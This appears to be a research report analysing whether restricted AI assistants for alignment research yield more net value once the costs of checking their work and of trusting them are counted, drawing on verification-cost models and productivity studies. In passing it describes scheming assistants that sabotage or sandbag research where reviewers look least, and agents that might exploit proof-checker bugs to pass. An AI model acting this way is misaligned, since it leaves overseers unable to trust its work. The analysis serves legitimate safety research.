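# The net research value of restricted AI assistants after the costs of checking and trust

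## Restricted research assistants and the case for using them

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and how to keep them in check when they might not. Some of it is experimental, such as training a model in a new way and measuring whether it deceives users less often, or probing the inside of a neural network for signs of what it is computing. Other work is closer to philosophy, such as working out what evidence would justify trusting a system more capable than its overseers. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, calls these empirical and conceptual research, and distinguishes both from direct alignment work, the engineering job of making a particular system better aligned.

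Companies that build advanced AI want AI to do a large share of this work. Jan Leike, who then co-led an alignment team at OpenAI, described such a plan in a 2023 podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. His team meant to train a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then ask it how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. By November 2026, frmsaul was calling AI help with safety research the labs' main alignment strategy in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*.

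*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a typical version of the plan in order to criticise it. Developers first build agents (AI systems that plan and act by themselves) that can do the experimental work, and confirm that these agents are not secretly working against them. The agents then help to gather safety evidence for the next, more capable generation, and take over more of the research with each generation. Once they outperform people at every relevant task, developers give them primary responsibility for the research.

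The reason for using restricted research assistants is speed. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that AI labour will probably accelerate the building of more capable AI. Safety work will fall behind if it has to wait for human researchers, who are few and slow. In *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Anthropic similarly says it wants safety research to keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

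An AI system capable enough to do serious alignment research may also be capable enough to do serious harm. Carlsmith hopes for what he calls a sweet spot, a stage at which AI systems can radically improve safety but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. He is not sure that it exists. The useful and dangerous abilities might arrive together, or AI might advance past the sweet spot before developers can get much done.

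A restricted assistant is an AI research assistant whose developers have deliberately limited its subject range, its dangerous skills or its ability to act. The aim is to build a system that has the useful abilities without the dangerous ones, so that the work comes from something that cannot yet cause a catastrophe. Another approach is to hold general-purpose systems at the right level of capability for as long as possible. This report always compares a restricted assistant with an unrestricted one, meaning the most capable general AI agent available for the same work at the same time.

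### Three kinds of restriction

**Narrow training** limits the subjects an assistant is good at. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) describes a small language model, of 8 billion parameters, trained only to predict which of two competing methods will score higher on a given benchmark. The model reads a research goal and a description of each method. The researchers built 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards, where the scores were known, and removed the results from the descriptions. On pairs kept back for testing, the model picked the winner 77.1 percent of the time. A group with hundreds of candidate ideas and enough computing power to try ten could use the model to help choose among them. But it cannot come up with ideas or run the experiments that would check its predictions.

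**Removing dangerous skills** restricts an assistant but leaves it general. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this on models too small to show any truly dangerous skill, so they used medicine as a stand-in. A classifier marked the medical words and word fragments in the training text, and the training process skipped them. The largest models, at 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology, other sciences or non-scientific subjects. Their grasp of medical text was about what an unfiltered model reaches with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

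Skills that developers suppress can come back if somebody retrains the model, which matters if outsiders can get hold of it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering the training data of a model with 6.9 billion parameters held up well against as many as 10,000 steps of further training meant to undo it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, so a field like virology should be an easier target than a habit like flattering the user. It is also not obvious what to filter out for an alignment assistant. Carlsmith, in a companion essay on automating alignment research, mentions human psychology, game theory and computer security as topics that people worry about AI systems learning. He adds that keeping a model from ever seeing them would be a big departure from the usual practice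 of training on internet text.

**No ability to act** restricts what the assistant does with what it knows. A mild form is sandboxing, where the system still works towards a goal but in a sealed environment with few ways to affect anything outside. The full form is a non-agentic assistant, which answers, predicts or explains without pursuing goals or taking actions of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a powerful system of this type called Scientist AI.

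There is already a modest working example of an assistant that does alignment work only by answering questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take in another model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, and to answer plain-English questions about them. One test used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, which is far from reliable, but the best earlier technique that also looked inside the model managed only 4 percent.

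A system can have one of these restrictions without the others, or several at once. A self-driving car is narrow but highly autonomous. A model with no knowledge of pathogens could still be a general agent with a web browser and a budget. The activation oracle is both narrow and unable to act, and a developer could also filter its training data.

### Restricted is not the same as weaker

A restricted model is different from one that is less dangerous only because it is worse at everything, such as last year's model or a smaller version of this year's. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, makes this distinction by separating autonomy, generality and intelligence. It treats systems that have all three as the hardest to control, and lists ways to limit each. AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold,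 has very high intelligence in one domain, almost no generality and no autonomy. A robotic lawn mower has autonomy but little generality or intelligence. In these terms, narrow training and removing skills reduce generality, and a ban on acting reduces autonomy. A merely weaker model has less intelligence but may keep all of its autonomy and generality.

The forecasting model shows the same separation in a research task. Before its special training, a model of that size did worse than a coin toss at picking the better idea. Afterwards it beat GPT-5, OpenAI's general model from 2025, which managed 61.1 percent. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, a study from *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025)

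, had found much the same a year earlier. Its version of GPT-4.1, which had extra training on 6,000 past pairs of ideas and a tool for looking up papers, reached 63.6 percent accuracy. Leading general models of the time did no better than guessing, even with the same tool. Both results show that a narrow assistant can be good at its own job, but neither shows that one would beat the best general agents of late 2026, which are much stronger than GPT-5.

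The later arguments depend on the difference between a restricted model and a weaker one. A weaker model makes more mistakes of every kind, so its work should need more checking, and it may still have every tool and know about every dangerous subject. If restricted assistants have an advantage, it must come from the specific things their developers removed. The proposal to use general systems that are only just capable enough for the work relies instead on those systems being weak.

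In practice, restricting an assistant may also make it somewhat weaker overall. The Singapore agenda notes that suppressing a skill after training also removes some good uses of that skill, and filtering can lower the quality of the training data. A fair test would compare the restricted assistant with both the best general agent and a general model of about its own strength, since otherwise nobody could tell whether the restriction or the weakness produced the result.

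### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and scheming

The value of an assistant's work depends a good deal on whether anyone can tell that it is right. Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear success criteria on which experts agree. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether it was done well.

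Alignment research has plenty of both crisp and fuzzy tasks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents the fairly crisp task of finding a training method that lowers a model's score on public benchmarks for deception or for susceptibility to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to bypass its safeguards). Another crisp task is the auditing game, in which one team plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another has to find it. Deciding what such results mean is fuzzy. A better result on a deception benchmark may show that the model is more honest, or only that it has learned what the benchmark tests for, and a safety technique that works on today's models may not work on smarter ones. Choosing which benchmarks to build is also fuzzy, which is why Cotton-Barratt counts it with conceptual research.

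Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Anyone can say whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down the rule they used. The troublesome fuzzy tasks are those that people systematically misjudge. Bowkis and colleagues argue that these could fill automated alignment research with undetected errors, even if the agents are honest. Crisp tasks also have fuzzy parts. For example, an agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to read an ambiguous transcript.

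A separate worry is that an assistant might be scheming, which Bowkis and colleagues define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. This definition excludes isolated cheating, such as rigging a test to get a better score. A scheming research assistant could sabotage its work or hold back its best work, and it would do so where reviewers are least likely to look.

Carlsmith thinks scheming requires a system that understands its own situation, makes and carries out plans, and cares about long-term outcomes. He doubts that all alignment research needs such a system. The field has a long-term goal, but an AI doing one part of the work could have a short-term target, and AIs that are not agents might do some of the work. He also reports the opposing view that any AI able to do serious science at the level of top humans would be a schemer by default. If that is right, a restricted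 assistant would have to stay below that level or do something other than serious science to avoid scheming.

### The argument and its counter-premise

The case for restricted assistants depends on comparing assistants by net research value. This is the value of the work people finally use, minus the effort of checking and repairing it, the harm from errors they missed, and the effort of making sure they can trust the assistant. The usual objection, that restricted assistants produce less, is about raw output, meaning what an assistant produces before anyone checks it.

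1. Restricted outputs are easier to check. A reviewer needs less time to accept or reject a ranking, a prediction or an answer to one familiar type of question than a long piece of open-ended work.
2. Restricted outputs contain fewer low-quality errors, the kind a careful researcher would not make, such as an invented citation or a claim of success for an unfinished job.
3. People can rely on restricted assistants at lower cost. An assistant that cannot act, or that lacks the skills to do great damage, needs less auditing, monitoring and containment.
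4. Therefore the gap in raw output between restricted and unrestricted assistants overstates the real loss from using restricted ones.

If the argument is right, the unrestricted assistant may still come out ahead, but by less than a count of papers, experiments or lines of code would suggest. The premises are separate claims, and a premise could be true of an assistant that cannot act but false of one that only lacks some dangerous skill. No published study appears to have compared restricted and unrestricted assistants on alignment research after accounting for the effort of checking their work, so the evidence for each premise is indirect.

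However, restriction may remove the most valuable contributions. Alignment research draws on an unusually wide range of subjects, including some that a cautious developer would want to leave out. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* singles out the ability to do AI research and development as the most worrying capability. Yet Cotton-Barratt, who also writes for Forethought, notes that automating empirical alignment research takes nearly the same capabilities as automating research that makes AI more powerful. A developer who removed the ability to do the second might lose most of the ability to do the first. Limiting a model to narrow tasks has a similar drawback, since a model that can only rank other people's ideas will never supply the idea that changes what the field works on. If a few such ideas account for most of the value of alignment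 research, the difference in raw output between restricted and unrestricted assistants could understate the loss.

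## How to count net research value

Some of the burden of using an AI assistant falls on people other than its user, often months later. Measuring the assistant's output or the user's speed misses this burden. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) sets out a way to include it. The paper covers office work and programming, but its method applies to research with little change.

### The clock and the ledger

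Lijo imagines two analysts who ask the same model for a one-page brief with figures from three companies' accounts. Writing the brief by hand takes 90 minutes. One analyst checks the draft against the accounts, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst's measured time saving is larger, but that brief went out with two wrong figures that somebody will have to deal with.

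On what Lijo calls the ledger view, time saved is measured by comparing two whole workflows, one with the tool and one without, each followed until somebody uses the result. Errors that turn up later count against the workflow that failed to catch them. In research, people might build a series of experiments on a false result, or a company might adopt a safety measure because of one. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a paper on research done with AI, treats postponed checking as a debt for much the same reason. An AI system can produce a derivation or a literature review in moments, but checking it may mean reading the original sources or repeating an experiment, which takes time even when the work is sound.

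To measure both sides, Lijo would have an independent auditor examine the finished work from each workflow without knowing which is which. This gives two numbers:

- Time saved is 1 − T₁/T₀, where T₁ is the average working time with the tool and T₀ the average without it.
- Excess escaped errors are the share of finished work with an error when people use the tool, minus the share with an error when they do not. The number is negative if the tool catches more mistakes than it introduces.

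If a tool saves time but lets more errors through, whether to use it depends on how long an escaped error takes to fix. Lijo does not choose a figure for this. The break-even figure is the minutes saved per task divided by the extra escaped errors per task. For example, a tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks breaks even at 600 minutes per error, so it is worth using only if people can fix an escaped error in less than ten hours. A tool that is slower but lets fewer errors through is worth using only if an escaped error takes longer to fix than the break-even figure.

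Lijo applies this to an experiment in which management consultants worked on a problem picked because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5 percent of them got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60 percent were right. At these rates, using GPT-4 saves time only if each additional wrong answer takes less than about 47 minutes to undo. That is longer than the whole task took by hand, but few wrong recommendations to a client can be undone that quickly.

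The same method can compare two assistants. The more harm undetected errors do, the stronger the case for a restricted assistant that does less work but lets fewer errors through.

### How long a reviewer should check

The ledger records how many errors escaped. To explain why they escaped, Lijo uses a simple model of a reviewer checking a draft. The model is borrowed from the wartime theory of searching for things at sea.

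The draft contains an error with probability q. If there is one, the time it takes to find is random, with an exponential distribution and an average of k minutes. The chance that the error is still hidden after V minutes of checking is then e^(−V/k). With k at 10 minutes, about 37 percent of errors survive ten minutes of checking and 14 percent survive twenty. An error that the reviewer finds costs R minutes to repair. One that escapes costs c minutes later on, and c is larger than R. Leaving out the time spent on prompting and waiting, the expected cost of using the draft is

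V + q × (R × (1 − e^(−V/k)) + c × e^(−V/k))

Another minute of checking costs one minute. In return it gives a small chance of finding the error, q × e^(−V/k) / k, and finding it saves c − R minutes. The reviewer should stop once this expected saving has fallen to one minute. Solving for V gives the best checking time:

V = k ln(q/q∗), where q∗ = k/(c − R)

The threshold q∗ is the error rate below which checking an assistant's drafts takes more time than it saves, so the reviewer should use them unchecked. In Lijo's illustration, k is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so the threshold is about 0.85 percent.

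When the assistant's error rate q is above the threshold q∗, putting the best checking time back into the formula for surviving errors makes q cancel out, and the share of drafts with an escaped error is exactly q∗. The reviewer keeps checking until the remaining risk no longer justifies another minute, and that stopping point depends only on how hard errors are to find and how much harm they do. A better model therefore shortens the check but doesn't reduce the share of drafts with an escaped error, until q falls to q∗ and checking is no longer worthwhile.

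Even the gain in speed is smaller than accuracy scores suggest. Cutting the error rate tenfold saves about 2.3 × k minutes of checking, whether the rate falls from 10 percent to 1 or from 1 percent to 0.1, provided the threshold is below these rates. Lowering k reduces the total cost and also lowers the threshold in proportion, so fewer errors escape. In this model, then, whether restricted outputs are easier to check should matter more than whether they contain fewer errors.

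Lijo's exact results depend on strong assumptions: each draft has at most one error that matters, repairs always work, and the reviewer knows q. Learning q takes many audits, and a reviewer who underestimates it will check too little and lose more later than the measured time savings. When Lijo tried other detection curves, the escape rate was no longer constant as q changed. It also varied slightly when the reviewer stopped at the first error found. In that version, 0.84 percent of drafts went out with an error when 2 percent had one at the start, and 0.60 percent when 30 percent did.

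For research, the most doubtful assumption is that a reviewer who looks for long enough will find any error. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses nearly the same detection curve but adds a floor, a share of errors that no amount of review removes. The floor would be high for the fuzzy tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues, which people systematically misjudge. Longer checks don't remove these errors, and each one later incurs the full cost c.

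Bartolucci and Vivo also account for errors that escape review, which in their model come back as extra work for the same team. Most tasks get quicker with AI, but a few take far longer than they would have by hand and hold up everything waiting behind them, so the team can slow down even as the average time per task falls. If a team already has more work than it can handle, AI relieves it only if review time plus expected rework is less than the time the task takes by hand, however quickly AI produces drafts.

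### Sudden switches between checking and not checking

Lijo's reviewer already has a draft, but *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) starts earlier, with a worker who decides whether to give a task to AI and how much effort to put into checking the result. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand. Workers differ in how easily they can do the task themselves and in how reliably they catch AI errors for a given amount of effort.

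Huang and colleagues prove that the best choice is always one of three. Workers who are efficient at the task but poor at checking should do it by hand. Those who are inefficient at the task and poor at checking should delegate it without checking. Everybody else should delegate and check.

In the basic model, a worker delegates either all the tasks or none, because each further task delegated brings the same net benefit for a given amount of checking. A tiny change in the worker or the AI can turn that benefit from slightly negative to slightly positive, and the worker then switches from doing everything by hand to delegating everything. The switch becomes gradual if Huang and colleagues add a penalty that rises more and more steeply with the amount delegated. Some real workers presumably face a penalty like that, for instance because they lose practice.

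A better AI can lower the quality of the final work. In an illustration by Huang and colleagues, the worker succeeds at the task 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. As the AI improves, more of the workers who are bad at checking prefer to delegate without checking, while the AI is still less reliable than they are. They save effort, and their employer gets more failures. This can happen even if no worker is careless or wrong about the AI, as long as a failure harms the employer more than the worker.

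To show how one might fit the model to data, Huang and colleagues use the records of a clinician who diagnosed 38 patient cases. The clinician matched the experts on every condition in 17 cases when working alone, and in 15 with the AI's help, while taking about a third less time. The AI alone matched them in 14. A difference of two cases for one person is weak evidence, but an evaluation that measured only time would count the AI's help as a success.

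For restricted assistants, these sudden switches could help or hurt. Making outputs modestly easier to check might lead reviewers who had been accepting everything to start checking properly, and the gain would then be larger than expected from a calculation that assumes gradual change. But a modest loss of usefulness might lead researchers to go back to doing the work by hand, and then it would not matter how easy the outputs were to check. It is less clear whether reviewers behave this abruptly, though the AI reviewers in one of Lijo's experiments mostly checked either everything or nothing.

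### A worked example

Suppose an unrestricted assistant produces an analysis that would take a researcher 480 minutes, and a restricted assistant produces a smaller one that would take 240 minutes. Each has an error in 20 percent of its outputs. A reviewer who finds an error needs 60 minutes to repair it, while a missed error results in a loss of 6,060 minutes, or about 100 hours. The only other difference is that an error takes 60 minutes on average to find in the unrestricted output and 10 in the restricted one. These numbers are invented, and the example ignores time spent prompting and waiting.

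| Minutes per output, unless marked | Unrestricted | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Human work replaced | 480 | 240 |
| Average time to find an error (k) | 60 | 10 |
| Share of outputs with an escaped error (q∗) | 1% | 0.17% |
| Checking | 180 | 48 |
| Repair | 11 | 12 |
| Later cost of escaped errors | 61 | 10 |
| Total cost | 252 | 70 |
| Net value | 228 | 170 |

The total cost in Lijo's model is k ln(q/q∗) + qR + k. The restricted assistant gives 50 percent of the unrestricted assistant's raw value and 75 percent of its net value. Each minute the reviewer spends on checking and repair yields about 2.8 minutes of net value with the restricted assistant and 1.2 with the unrestricted one. The restricted assistant is therefore the better choice if reviewers are scarce and there is enough suitable work.

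The result is very sensitive to k. If errors in the restricted output take 30 minutes to find instead of 10, its net value drops to 87 minutes. That is 38 percent of the unrestricted assistant's net value, compared with 50 percent in the raw comparison. The net and raw ratios are equal when k is about 23, and the advantage per reviewer minute disappears at about the same point. If restriction does not lower k, using the output takes 252 minutes and replaces 240 minutes of work, so the researcher should do the work by hand.

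Shorter outputs alone do not give the restricted assistant an advantage. A piece of work half as long might take half as long to search and contain half as many errors. Halving both k and q halves every cost in the model, so the net value also halves and the ratio stays at 50 percent. Evidence that short outputs take less time to read is therefore not enough to show that restriction makes outputs easier to check.

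Fewer errors could raise the restricted assistant's net value as much as easier checking would. But with k left at 60, the assistant's error rate would have to fall from 20 percent to about 1.2 percent for its net value to reach 170 minutes.

The comparison also depends on how much time an escaped error wastes. If it wastes only 11 hours, the restricted assistant's net value is 53 percent of the unrestricted one's, close to the raw figure. The gap narrows as the wasted time rises, and the two assistants break even at about 320 hours, or eight weeks of one person's work. A false result about whether a safety method works could easily waste more than that if several teams built on it. But many errors in alignment research waste little time, such as a bug in an exploratory experiment that nobody follows up.

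Errors that no reviewer can find would change the comparison more than any of this. Suppose 2 of the 20 percentage points of error in the unrestricted output are undetectable. The net value of that output falls from 228 minutes to about 115, and the restricted assistant is worth more if it has no such errors. If both assistants have them, the restricted one's value falls to about 51 minutes, or 45 percent of the unrestricted one's. A restriction that makes ordinary mistakes faster to find but does not remove undetectable ones would then have less relative value than in the raw comparison.

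The example leaves out trust cost, the audits, monitoring and containment that people need before they can rely on an assistant. It also ignores errors in the researcher's own work, which a full accounting would include. And it values an output by the hours of work it replaces, which makes little sense for an idea that no researcher would have had.

### Raw and net figures in practice

The best-documented gap between raw and net figures comes from office work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal memo or building a financial forecast. Professionals in each field compared the models' work with a human expert's without being told which was which. On the 220 tasks used for the speed comparison, human experts took an average of 404 minutes to complete a task, and reviewing a model's attempt took an average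 of 109 minutes.

GPT-5 produced its drafts 90 times faster than the experts. Patwardhan and colleagues then calculated how long a task would take if an expert reviewed the draft and redid the whole task whenever the draft was not better than the human version, which happened 61 percent of the time. This reduced the speedup from 90 times to 1.12 times. Letting the model try repeatedly before the expert stepped in raised it to 1.39 times. GPT-4o, an older model, was 327 times faster than the experts before review, but using it and then fixing the results took longer than doing the work by hand. Including review and repair after a single try reversed the speed ranking of the four models.

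These calculations may understate or overstate the speedup. They may understate it because many rejected drafts would need only a few corrections, and an expert would get quicker at reviewing with practice. Lijo recalculates the single-try figure with repair taking anywhere from no time to as long as a full redo, and gets a speedup for GPT-5 of between 1.12 and 3.56. Review takes 27 percent as long as the task, so even a perfect and instantaneous model could not make the work more than about 3.7 times faster if an expert spends that long on every draft. The calculations may overstate the speedup because Patwardhan and colleagues assume that review catches every bad draft and leave out the harm from catastrophic mistakes. Graders classed about 3 percent of GPT-5's losing drafts as catastrophic, for mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis.

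GDPval does not straightforwardly support restriction. The most capable of the four models had the best net result because its drafts needed redoing least often. The comparison shows that raw speed is a poor guide to the net result, but all four were general models, and none was designed to be easier to review.

The best-known experiment measuring time actually spent was in software development. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), the AI evaluation nonprofit METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, nearly all of which were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected to be 24 percent faster with AI, and afterwards they still believed they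 had been 20 percent faster.

Becker and colleagues found from screen recordings that programmers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and reading what the AI had written. They spent 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, interprets the slowdown as a case where explaining the task and checking the result took more time than the AI saved. That seems plausible, but checking at 9 percent cannot account for all of a 19 percent slowdown, and Becker and colleagues call their own analysis of the causes speculative. Lijo also reanalysed the data with a method better suited to so few programmers and got a range that just includes no effect, so the slowdown itself is less certain.

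The figure no longer describes current tools. METR began a second study in August 2025, but in February 2026 *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explained why the new data were unreliable. Many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent held back some tasks for the same reason, so the study missed the work where AI helps most. METR estimated that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for programmers from the original study, and 4 percent less for new recruits. Both uncertainty ranges include no change, and METR thinks the true gains were probably larger.

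By November 2026 METR had moved to a different kind of experiment. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a script for training a model run faster, using either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight. METR judged the scripts by their running time, which a computer can check with almost no effort, so in Lijo's terms k should have been low for both models and the stronger one could keep most of its lead. The weaker model was an older general agent rather than a restricted one, so the experiment doesn't directly test the effect of restriction.

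The gap between raw and net gains is still easy to see where people measure progress by the amount of code. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Because writing code is only part of research, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic models to estimate the effect on a researcher's total output. In all the models, total output more than doubled, but the increase may be well below eightfold. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the estimate.

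The later costs are harder to observe, but Faros AI, a company that collects data from software teams, has tried to measure them. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites the company's figures for 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than those gains. Faros AI has a commercial interest in the subject, and without a control group nobody can say how much of the increase the AI tools caused. Still, the figures cover costs that timing tasks would miss, and no comparable record exists for alignment research.

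## Are restricted outputs easier to check?

A reader checking a scientific result has to find its central claims, locate the evidence for each, identify the argument's assumptions, and decide whether the evidence supports the claims and the methods suit the question. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, gives roughly this list for research papers. Checking an assistant's work mainly involves following sources, reconstructing the reasoning, rerunning code or experiments, and judging whether the result is relevant to what people wanted to know.

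Ma expects reconstructing the reasoning to take much of the time needed to check a paper. An author has in mind the claims, evidence, assumptions and links between them, but prose drops many of the links. Every reader then has to rebuild them, although the author could have recorded them once. Ma therefore proposes publishing each paper with a "blueprint", a diagram of its claims and evidence that lets people check one short argument at a time.

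### What each restriction saves

Narrow training should reduce checking the most. In *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, Feng and Liu (2026) contrast narrow scientific models such as AlphaFold with general agents. A narrow model does one computational step in a process that people otherwise run themselves, while a general agent searches the literature, writes the code, analyses the data and drafts the paper. The user of a narrow model has one step to check and already knows why it matters, so judging relevance takes little effort. But people still have to do the other steps, and they make mistakes in those too.

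A narrow output can also be impossible to check by reading. When the forecasting model of Mule and colleagues picks between two methods, a reviewer has no sources to follow. The reviewer can find out whether the pick is right only by running both methods, which the model is meant to make unnecessary.

If an assistant can't take actions, reviewers don't have to check a long record of actions and changed files, but they also lose evidence that its suggestions work. An agent that says it has fixed a bug can provide the code, a test that used to fail and a log of the test passing. A non-agentic assistant can only describe the fix, so somebody else has to run it for the first time. For experimental work, this restriction may shift the work of testing to the researcher without reducing it.

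Removing dangerous skills seems to make an assistant's outputs almost no easier to check. A model without knowledge of virology will write much the same report on a deception benchmark as a model with it, and there is no obvious reason for the report to be shorter or clearer. Checking might even get harder on topics close to the removed subject if the assistant can't detect the gaps in its knowledge, though this is speculation.

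### Judging the work and judging where it came from

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of evaluating a piece of work. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader can examine what it says, which he calls output-focused evaluation, or consider who wrote it and how, which he calls process-focused evaluation. Most real judgments mix the two. A scientist reading a colleague's paper usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right, and takes that into account. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI system, so evaluators have to rely more on examining the output.

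Process-focused evaluation of an AI system relies largely on generalisation. Researchers observe the system on tasks where they can check its answers, and perhaps study its internal workings, to estimate how it will behave on tasks where they can't. A narrow assistant looks strongest under this kind of evaluation. The forecasting model gives only one type of answer, so a user who can't check its next prediction can still rely on its 77.1 percent record if the next pair of methods resembles those in the test.

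An unrestricted assistant does so many kinds of work that its record on one kind is less informative about another. However, a research group could test an unrestricted assistant on a single type of question and use it only for that. Its record would then be as informative as a restricted assistant's, at least if the assistant behaves the same way when it is not being tested.

Carlsmith also ranks research by how easily people can evaluate it:

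- Easiest are what he calls "number go up" tasks, where a clear metric measures success. Lowering a model's rate of flattery on a fixed test is an example.
- Next is normal science, where people also have to ask whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. He thinks humanity has a good record here, and credits experiments and formal methods such as mathematical proof.
- Hardest is conceptual research, where neither experiments nor proofs help much and the only way to evaluate a claim is to think and argue about it. Philosophy and futurism are his standard cases, and people in those fields disagree persistently.

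Carlsmith thinks much alignment research looks like normal science, which relies more on experiments than on proofs. He hopes that AI systems can automate this empirical research first, then run large numbers of experiments on oversight techniques to improve the methods for evaluating conceptual work.

The ranking depends on which tests exist for a claim, and restricting the assistant doesn't create any. An argument about whether today's safety methods will work on smarter systems is as hard to evaluate from a narrow model as from a general agent. If a developer restricts an assistant to tasks near the top of the ranking, its average output will be easier to check because the hard tasks have been left out. A group could get the same benefit by giving an unrestricted assistant the same easy tasks.

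### Size, form and ability

People who say that restricted outputs are easier to check may have any of three causes in mind.

One reason restricted outputs may be easier to check is their **size**. A ranking of ten ideas takes less time to read than a forty-page analysis. But a smaller output usually replaces less work too, and the worked example showed that halving every quantity doesn't change the comparison. Users can also ask an unrestricted assistant for a short answer.

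The **form** of an output also affects how easy it is to check. Code with tests, a claim with the exact passage supporting it, and a proof in a language that a computer can read are all easier to check than an essay. Unrestricted assistants can also present their work in these forms, and are often better at it.

The remaining cause is **ability**. A reviewer who knows as much as the producer can follow each step and is more likely to notice a trick. This is the only cause that comes from limited capability itself. But a restricted assistant isn't necessarily weak, and it may be far better than its user at the one thing it does. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein structures better than its users could unaided, so they have to check its predictions in other ways.

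In a recent example from mathematics, the most capable systems did not produce the work that was hardest to check, though they should have if ability were the main cause of the difficulty.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alpöge published no human-readable paper and that written versions came to more than 250,000 pages.

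The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct.

1. **The formal statement says what it should.** The statement was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year earlier. It takes up only a few lines.
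2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the version in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

A proof checker is a fairly small program, but it can have bugs. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026. Some people worried that an AI agent asked for a proof might exploit a bug because that was easier than proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being told to, but he wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. That formal proof assumes set theory.

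The checking was quick. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the checker con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds using 64 threads, and that an older independent checker took about 28 minutes using 80 threads. Within a week, other Anthropic staff and Claude had rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines. According to Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, six checkers accepted this shorter version in a five-hour run.

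This proof was enormous, and one of the most capable systems in existence produced it. Finding a logical error in it would still have taken minutes or hours of computer time and very little human effort, and the checkers would have given the same verdict whoever had written it. The proof's form affected the difficulty of checking so much that its size and the system's ability hardly mattered. A less capable assistant that could only sketch the argument in prose might have left number theorists with years of checking.

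Proofs are this easy to check because volunteers spent years building Mathlib and several programmers had already written independent checkers. Alignment research has no comparable library and no formal definition of deception or good intentions that experts accept, so most of its claims could not be checked this way today, whichever assistant produced them.

### Grading informal solutions by hand

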